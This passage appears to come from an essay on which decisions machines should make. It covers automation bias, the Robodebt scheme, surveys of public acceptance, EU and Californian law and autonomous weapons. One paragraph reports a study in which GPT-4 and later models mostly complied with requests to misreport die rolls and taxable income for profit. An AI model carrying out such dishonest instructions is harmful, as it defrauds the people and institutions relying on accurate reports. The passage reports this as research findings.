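Neither the adviser nor the Socratic assistant is neutral. Erler and Müller warn that a company could design an adviser to steer users towards its own or its business partners' products. They suggest that independent bodies could certify advisers, and that advisers should justify each recommendation in detail. The Socratic assistant could also steer people. For example, a company that sells eggs could have it ask about prices but never about whether the hens are caged.

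An adviser's recommendation may also depend on irrelevant details. When Dickerson and colleagues put their 14 kidney choices in a different order, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preferred patient in 43% of them, although Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none. A doctor who asked Gemini 2.0 Flash about two patients might not realise that its answer depended on which cases she had asked about earlier.

It is less clear how people respond to such advice. Dickerson and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated an LLM's moral advice as more balanced or empathetic than a human's, but were still reluctant to give machines moral authority. They also cite work by Garcia and colleagues, who found that people could recognise AI-written moral reasoning by its language and might discount decisions they thought a machine had made. So people may like the advice until they know, or guess, where it came from.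 But these findings mostly concern what people think of the advice, which can differ from how much it influences them.

### Approving what the machine proposes

In many offices, a machine proposes a decision, which takes effect once an official approves it. This arrangement can combine a machine's consistency with a person's judgement only if the official can tell when the machine is wrong.

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake, and experts make both. A nurse makes an omission error if she overlooks a patient's worsening condition because the monitor has not sounded an alarm. She makes a commission error if she gives the dose shown on the screen even though the patient's chart contradicts it.

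Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, and that most of the evidence is against this. A ban on fully automated decisions achieves little by itself, because an agency can get round it by paying someone to approve whatever the machine decides.

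People who do use their discretion often use it badly. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrule risk tools, usually to jail defendants whom the tool recommends releasing. Some of these decisions may reflect a moral disagreement about how bad it is to release an offender, rather than a failure to oversee the tool. But such disagreement cannot excuse another of Green's findings, that judges often treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, overriding many of their tool's errors.

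Reviewing a program's decisions can increase the number of mistakes even when the reviewer catches real ones. Suppose a program makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects ten of them. If she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 970 correct decisions, she adds about 19 mistakes, and the total rises from 30 to 39. To reduce the total, she would have to wrongly overturn less than about 1% of the correct decisions. As the program improves, she has to be more careful, even though she has less reason to stay alert.

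Green also objects that human review makes people feel safe about systems they should have rejected, and lets agencies and software companies blame a junior official when something goes wrong. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm for this kind of decision, with evidence that its plan for human review works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process. People would then do much of their part in the decision by choosing the system rather than by judging each case. Voters could still approve a bad system, but they would have the evidence before anyone got hurt.

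### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, had neither kind of oversight. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight because their benefit depended on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the government set up in 2022, found that the scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*. The program took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

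Suppose a student works full-time for the first half of the tax year and earns 26,000 dollars. She then goes back to university, earns nothing, and claims benefits for 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits, but the program would count 1,000 dollars a fortnight as unreported income and calculate that she owed money back.

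Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayments from many people who owed nothing. It affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the scheme recovered 1.76 billion Australian dollars with little or no human oversight, and that an inquiry attributed at least three suicides to it. The government has since agreed to refunds and compensation worth about 2.4 billion dollars, more than the 1.7 billion it had hoped to recover.

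In Australia, the machine used averaging to estimate what somebody earned in a given fortnight. That is a question of fact, which a payslip can answer, and the averaging often got it wrong. Officials made the moral decision to demand money on such weak evidence and leave poor people to prove that they did not owe it. The Independent reports that they went ahead even though they knew the scheme was unlawful.

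A caseworker who looked at the student's file could have asked when she had worked, but with the calculation, nobody had to ask. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals. The scheme continued anyway. Reviewing individual cases could cancel a debt without stopping the program from producing thousands more. This supports Green's view that people need to examine the system itself, but it also shows that examination is of little use if the officials in charge ignore the result.

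### Cheating by dial

Robodebt's officials could have known exactly what their program did. Many newer systems let people state a goal and leave the method to the machine, which makes it easier not to know what it does. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take advantage of this.

Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen, and for each roll they earned as many cents as the number reported. In the first study, 597 people were randomly assigned to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 2. Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, from an honest player, an occasional cheat or a player who always reported a 6. The rest set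 a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half used it, and their honesty rates were much the same.

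The last row slightly exaggerates the effect because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But people did not turn it at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, compared with the one in six expected by chance. The cheating by a quarter of the rule-writers is also hard to explain away, because they had to spell out each lie.

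Other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, for a person or for an LLM. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating in the die game, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. But when asked to cheat as much as possible, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time, even though the people were paid to comply. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Later models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, also mostly complied. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's request, but somebody would have to write such a ban for every task.

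The stakes in the die game were tiny, at most 60 cents. Delegation also does not necessarily make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people more prosocial in a game about avoiding a shared loss. The way people give their instructions seems to matter a good deal. A hospital director who tells a machine to improve the hospital's survival rate may get a policy of turning away the sickest patients without asking for it. If she had to write that rule herself, she would find it much harder to overlook what it meant for those patients.

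## Where do the public and the law draw the line?

A hospital that lets a machine rank its patients needs people to accept the results and must obey the law. Psychologists have asked thousands of people which decisions they would leave to machines, and lawmakers have begun to require human involvement in some of them. Neither the public nor the law divides decisions neatly into technical and moral ones.

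### Parole, surgery and missiles

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine online studies in the United States and Canada. In most of them, some participants read about a human who had to make a serious decision and others about a computer in the same position. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for the human or computer to make the decision.

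In the medical story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. The table gives the average ratings for this and other decisions.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
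| Whether to operate on Jason, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Whether to operate on Jason, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Whether to fire a missile, which misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred the human even when Jason recovered. They also preferred a human officer when the missile killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few bystanders. Bigman and Gray conclude that the aversion does not depend on expecting machines to get worse results. But one good outcome is weak evidence of competence, so participants may have thought the computer was lucky and would do worse next time.

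Bigman and Gray attribute the gap in acceptability to a perception that machines lack a complete mind. Participants in the parole study rated how well each decision-maker could think and plan, and how much it could feel emotions such as fear, guilt and compassion. The computer averaged 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while the human committee averaged 3.88 and 3.70. Across the parole, medical and military studies, these perceived differences statistically accounted for much of the gap. When Jason recovered, however, only the thinking ratings clearly mattered.

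This correlation does not show that people object *because* the machine cannot feel. Bigman and Gray tested that explanation by giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions. Its average rating for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that a computer with feelings may have seemed creepy, cancelling any benefit. Participants also still doubted that it felt much.

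More people accepted the machine when it only gave advice. Of 100 people asked who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone.

Skill mattered too, at least when people could compare the doctor with the computer. If both made decisions that turned out well 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. If the computer's success rate was 95%, 72% chose it. The other 28% preferred a doctor whose decisions turned out badly five times as often. That is a far greater harm to accept for a human decision than two extra days in prison, although these participants were only imagining that a child would bear it. When separate groups each rated a single decider, the computer with the 95% success rate was rated no higher than an average doctor.

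Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not test whether people are equally averse to machines making decisions with no moral side. Their studies therefore show that people dislike machines making some moral decisions, but not that the moral side is the reason.

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) offer another explanation in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. They found that people think algorithms are more likely than humans to maximise some measured outcome, and object to this when a decision involves a moral trade-off. On this account, people might reject a ventilator program because they expect it to consider only the number of survivors.

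The expectation that machines maximise is true of only some of them. The kidney exchange program put the number of transplants first, but Cheung and colleagues found an omission bias in LLMs, which works against maximising. Someone who objects to machines because they maximise should check whether the particular machine does.

Chicago Booth Review, summarising this research, contrasts finding a route with deciding which patients to treat first. It advises organisations to consider giving a human the final say when a decision has a clear moral impact, partly because this makes the decision feel more acceptable. But as Green warned, human review can also make people accept a system they should reject.

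### A hundred uses of AI

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered many more decisions. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 12 items from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). They also ticked whether each one was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability.

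| What the AI does | Average acceptability | Share who called it risky |
|---|---|---|
| Decides whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% |
| Decides whether to launch conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97% |
| Sets criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% |
| Flies passenger planes with no pilot on board | 1.94 | 93% |
| Controls air traffic without human oversight | 2.20 | 85% |
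| Makes hiring decisions without human review | 2.73 | 64% |
| Determines who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% |
| Decides how urgently emergency patients need treatment | 3.75 | 68% |

People accepted a machine that decides which patients can wait more readily than one that flies a plane. If they sorted decisions into technical and moral ones, they should have done the opposite. Flying a plane is largely technical, since the airline has fixed the destination and everyone agrees on what a safe landing is, whereas deciding which patients can wait means ranking their claims on the doctors' time.

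The wording may explain part of this. The plane had no pilots and the air traffic system had no human oversight, whereas "using AI to triage patients" leaves room for a nurse to check the result. People seem to care about whether a human is still involved, as well as what the machine decides.

The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. Reduced accountability affected ratings of organisations' uses of AI but had little effect on ratings of personal uses, which makes sense if people worry about having nobody to blame.

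These figures may exaggerate how well the qualities explain acceptability, because the same people supplied both sets of answers. Someone who already disliked a use might have ticked "risky" for that reason. To allow for this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the people who accepted a use and the people who rejected it. The qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability. Nobody asked participants whether a use involved weighing people's claims against each other, so we can't tell whether their answers would have improved the predictions.

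### Making rules and enforcing them

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the distinction. It separates moral decision-making from *moral compliance*, upholding moral rules that somebody else has made.

In their most direct comparison, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid using forced labour. Some read that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to enforce them, while others read that it needed someone to work out what its standards should be. Participants then rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, using a slider from 0 (human) to 100 (AI).

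People clearly preferred a human to set the standards (an average of 34.5) but had no clear preference about who should enforce them (46.9). When giving their reasons, 52% of those who read about setting standards mentioned something special about moral situations, such as their emotional side, compared with 33% of those who read about enforcing them. People who read about enforcement were more likely to mention that an AI has no selfish motives.

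In four earlier studies, people did prefer an AI enforcer to a human one. For example, they rated a bank 5.24 out of 7 on average when an AI supervised its ethics, and 4.21 when an executive did. But the participants also read that the bank paid its executives according to its profits, so this result shows only that people prefer an AI to somebody with a financial reason to ignore misconduct.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that this suspicion of human motives explains the preference. If so, the AI's advantage should have disappeared when people learned that the enforcer, whether human or AI, had already put profit before ethics, but it did not. The researchers suggest that people's belief that humans are more selfish was too firm for one piece of information to change. They may be right, but we would also expect this result if suspicion of human motives were not the main explanation.

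Enforcing a clear standard is close to a technical decision, so this is the best evidence that the public recognises something like the distinction between technical and moral decisions. But the line isn't always clear in practice. An enforcer who finds workers doing overtime because they fear losing their jobs still has to decide whether that counts as forced labour.

### What attitudes can prove

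Surveys show what people find acceptable, but people can be wrong about that. A survey in 1900 would probably have found most people averse to women judges, but their aversion would not have justified barring women from becoming judges.

Some aversion to machines comes from people overestimating their own abilities. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) describes a survey in which the typical American driver claimed to be among the best 25% of drivers and thought that two-thirds of crashes would not happen if everyone drove as they did. Someone who believes this will want a self-driving car to be far safer than the average human before allowing it on the road, and people will die in ordinary crashes in the meantime.

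People can also be too relaxed. The Americans in Eriksson's survey were fairly close to neutral about using AI to decide who gets benefits, but Robodebt, which most of them had probably never heard of, showed how much harm an automated benefits system can do.

The findings also depend on whose attitudes researchers measure. Bonnefon and colleagues cite growing evidence that groups who fear biased treatment by humans are among the least averse to machine decisions. Marcus, who watched judges treat his brothers unfairly, would fit this pattern. Most participants in these studies were judging somebody else's trial or operation, so their answers are weak evidence of what defendants and patients want.

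Bonnefon and colleagues discuss a proposal for combining public opinion with expert judgement. If experts agree and the public is divided, governments should probably follow the experts and explain why. If experts reasonably disagree about a moral question and the public agrees, public opinion may settle it, as long as the agreement appears consistently in different surveys and does not come from prejudice. The hardest case is when the public agrees on the opposite of the experts' view.

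Philosophers reasonably disagree about whether sentencing should stay with humans, and the American public seems strongly opposed to leaving it to AI. Under this proposal, a legislature would have some reason to keep human judges for now. That reason could weaken, since people with more experience of AI tend to find its uses more acceptable. Experience may reassure them, or people who already like AI may use it more.

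Attitudes also have practical consequences whether or not they are justified. A safer car saves nobody if people refuse to ride in it.

### European rights and duties

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has "legal effects" on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples recruitment without any human involvement and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

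The right has large exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. In these two cases, Article 22 gives people a right to human review, which is less than the right to a human decision that Susienka wants.

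The word "solely" also leaves a loophole for the token human approval that Green criticised. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole. A lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

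The Court reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have a gap in legal protection. The lender would not normally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had not made the decision.

For Aristotle, estimating whether someone will repay a loan is not a decision. The Court treated it as one because lenders usually act on the estimate. This makes sense if a lender refuses almost everyone with a low score, because the person who signs the refusal then adds very little. It also means that the same score can count as a decision at one bank but not at another, depending on how each uses it.

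The EU's AI Act mainly puts duties on the organisations that build and use AI. Article 14 requires designers to ensure that high-risk systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Green's evidence casts doubt on whether such oversight will work as well as lawmakers hope.

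The Act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants, assessing borrowers, deciding who can get public benefits, and helping judges apply the law. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as some medical devices, can also be high-risk. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

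The Act comes closest to the technical–moral distinction in an exemption. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". Software that files job applications by date could qualify, but not if it also profiles the applicants. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

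Elsewhere, the Act restricts a purely technical task. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. The task is technical because researchers could check the predictions against later events, but the ban applies however accurate they are. The Americans in Eriksson's survey gave AI crime prediction in general an average rating of exactly 4, the neutral point.

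### Firing by computer

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. The decision to fire someone can be almost technical or plainly moral. Suppose a warehouse dismisses anyone who misses three shifts without giving notice. An AI system that enforces this policy only has to check the attendance records. But suppose the warehouse has to cut one of two jobs, and one worker is faster while the other has worked there for twenty years and has three children. Choosing between them is a moral decision because it means weighing one worker's speed against the other's long service and family.

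A ban on firing by AI alone covers both cases, because somebody loses a job in each. Aristotle's point about equity applies to warehouse policies as much as to laws, so there is good reason to want a human even for the missed shifts. The worker may have been unconscious in hospital, which the attendance records would not show, and the manager who wrote the policy would surely have made an exception.

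### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote operator chooses its targets.

International humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions to protect civilians and avoid disproportionate harm to them. These duties involve technical questions of fact, such as whether a man is carrying a rifle or a spade, and moral questions that no sensor can settle, such as whether destroying a command post is worth the likely deaths of the family next door.

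Countries have discussed further rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the countries instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

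Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the conference's chair called the two-year mandate a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch described it as "pushing the can down the road".

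The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Under this proposal, a navy might still use a system that shoots down incoming missiles. Distinguishing weapons by their targets sometimes also separates technical decisions from moral ones, since shooting down a missile over open sea rarely involves weighing lives. But a weapon that attacks only ammunition depots may find one beside a school, and somebody would then have to decide how many children's deaths destroying the depot could justify. The weapons that aren't banned therefore need restrictions, such as limits on where an army may use them.

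A ban on robots that target people would apply even to a robot that spared more civilians than human soldiers do, as Arkin hopes robots eventually will. Supporters of the ban can reply that nobody has shown a robot doing this in a real war, and that armies will want to use the weapons long before anybody has shown it.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check that either country complies.

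It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a machine could still supply the warning that prompts that decision. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If a president has ten minutes to respond and no evidence except a computer's warning, having a human make the final decision may achieve little.

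Americans in Eriksson's survey found AI control of conventional missiles almost exactly as unacceptable as AI control of nuclear ones, but governments treat the two very differently. One likely reason is that governments expect autonomous conventional weapons to help them win wars, but give up little by keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

### Effects on a person

Most of these rules depend on how a decision affects a person, and it makes little difference whether the decision is technical or moral. Four examples show this for Article 22, all with a machine deciding alone.

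| Decision | Technical or moral? | Does Article 22 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan under terms the lender has fixed | Mostly technical | Yes |
| Choosing which of two patients gets the ventilator | Moral | Yes |
| Choosing a driver's route | Technical | No, the effect is too small |
| Choosing which town gets a new clinic | Moral | No, it is not a decision about a particular person |

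A test of effects has practical advantages. Someone who is refused a loan knows the effect, but she cannot see whether the lender's program contains a value judgement, and the lender may not know either. The designers of the hospital software that predicted costs apparently thought they were making a technical choice, so a law that covered only moral decisions might never have reached them. Testing effects also means that nobody has to separate the technical and moral parts of a mixed decision before the law applies.

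The disadvantage is that the law may require human involvement even where it makes decisions worse. A serious effect on someone is a reason to want an accurate decision and a way to challenge it, but it does not show that a person would decide more accurately, and a careless reviewer can add more mistakes than she removes.

The last row of the table shows a bigger gap. A health service's choice of where to build a clinic may determine who reaches a doctor in time, but it is not a decision about any individual patient. The same is true of writing a hospital's guidelines or setting the level of risk at which courts send defendants to jail. These are the original decisions that Alrawashdeh would reserve for people. Under Article 22, a machine could write the guidelines as long as a nurse applied them to each patient, which is nearly the opposite of what she recommends.

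The SCHUFA judgment shifted legal scrutiny from the refusal of a loan to the score behind it. Someone must first choose what a score should measure, and that choice caused most of the harm in the American hospitals. Discrimination law can sometimes cover that choice, because a general rule may be unlawful if it puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. But a court would then judge whether the rule was fair, regardless of whether a person or a machine had written it.
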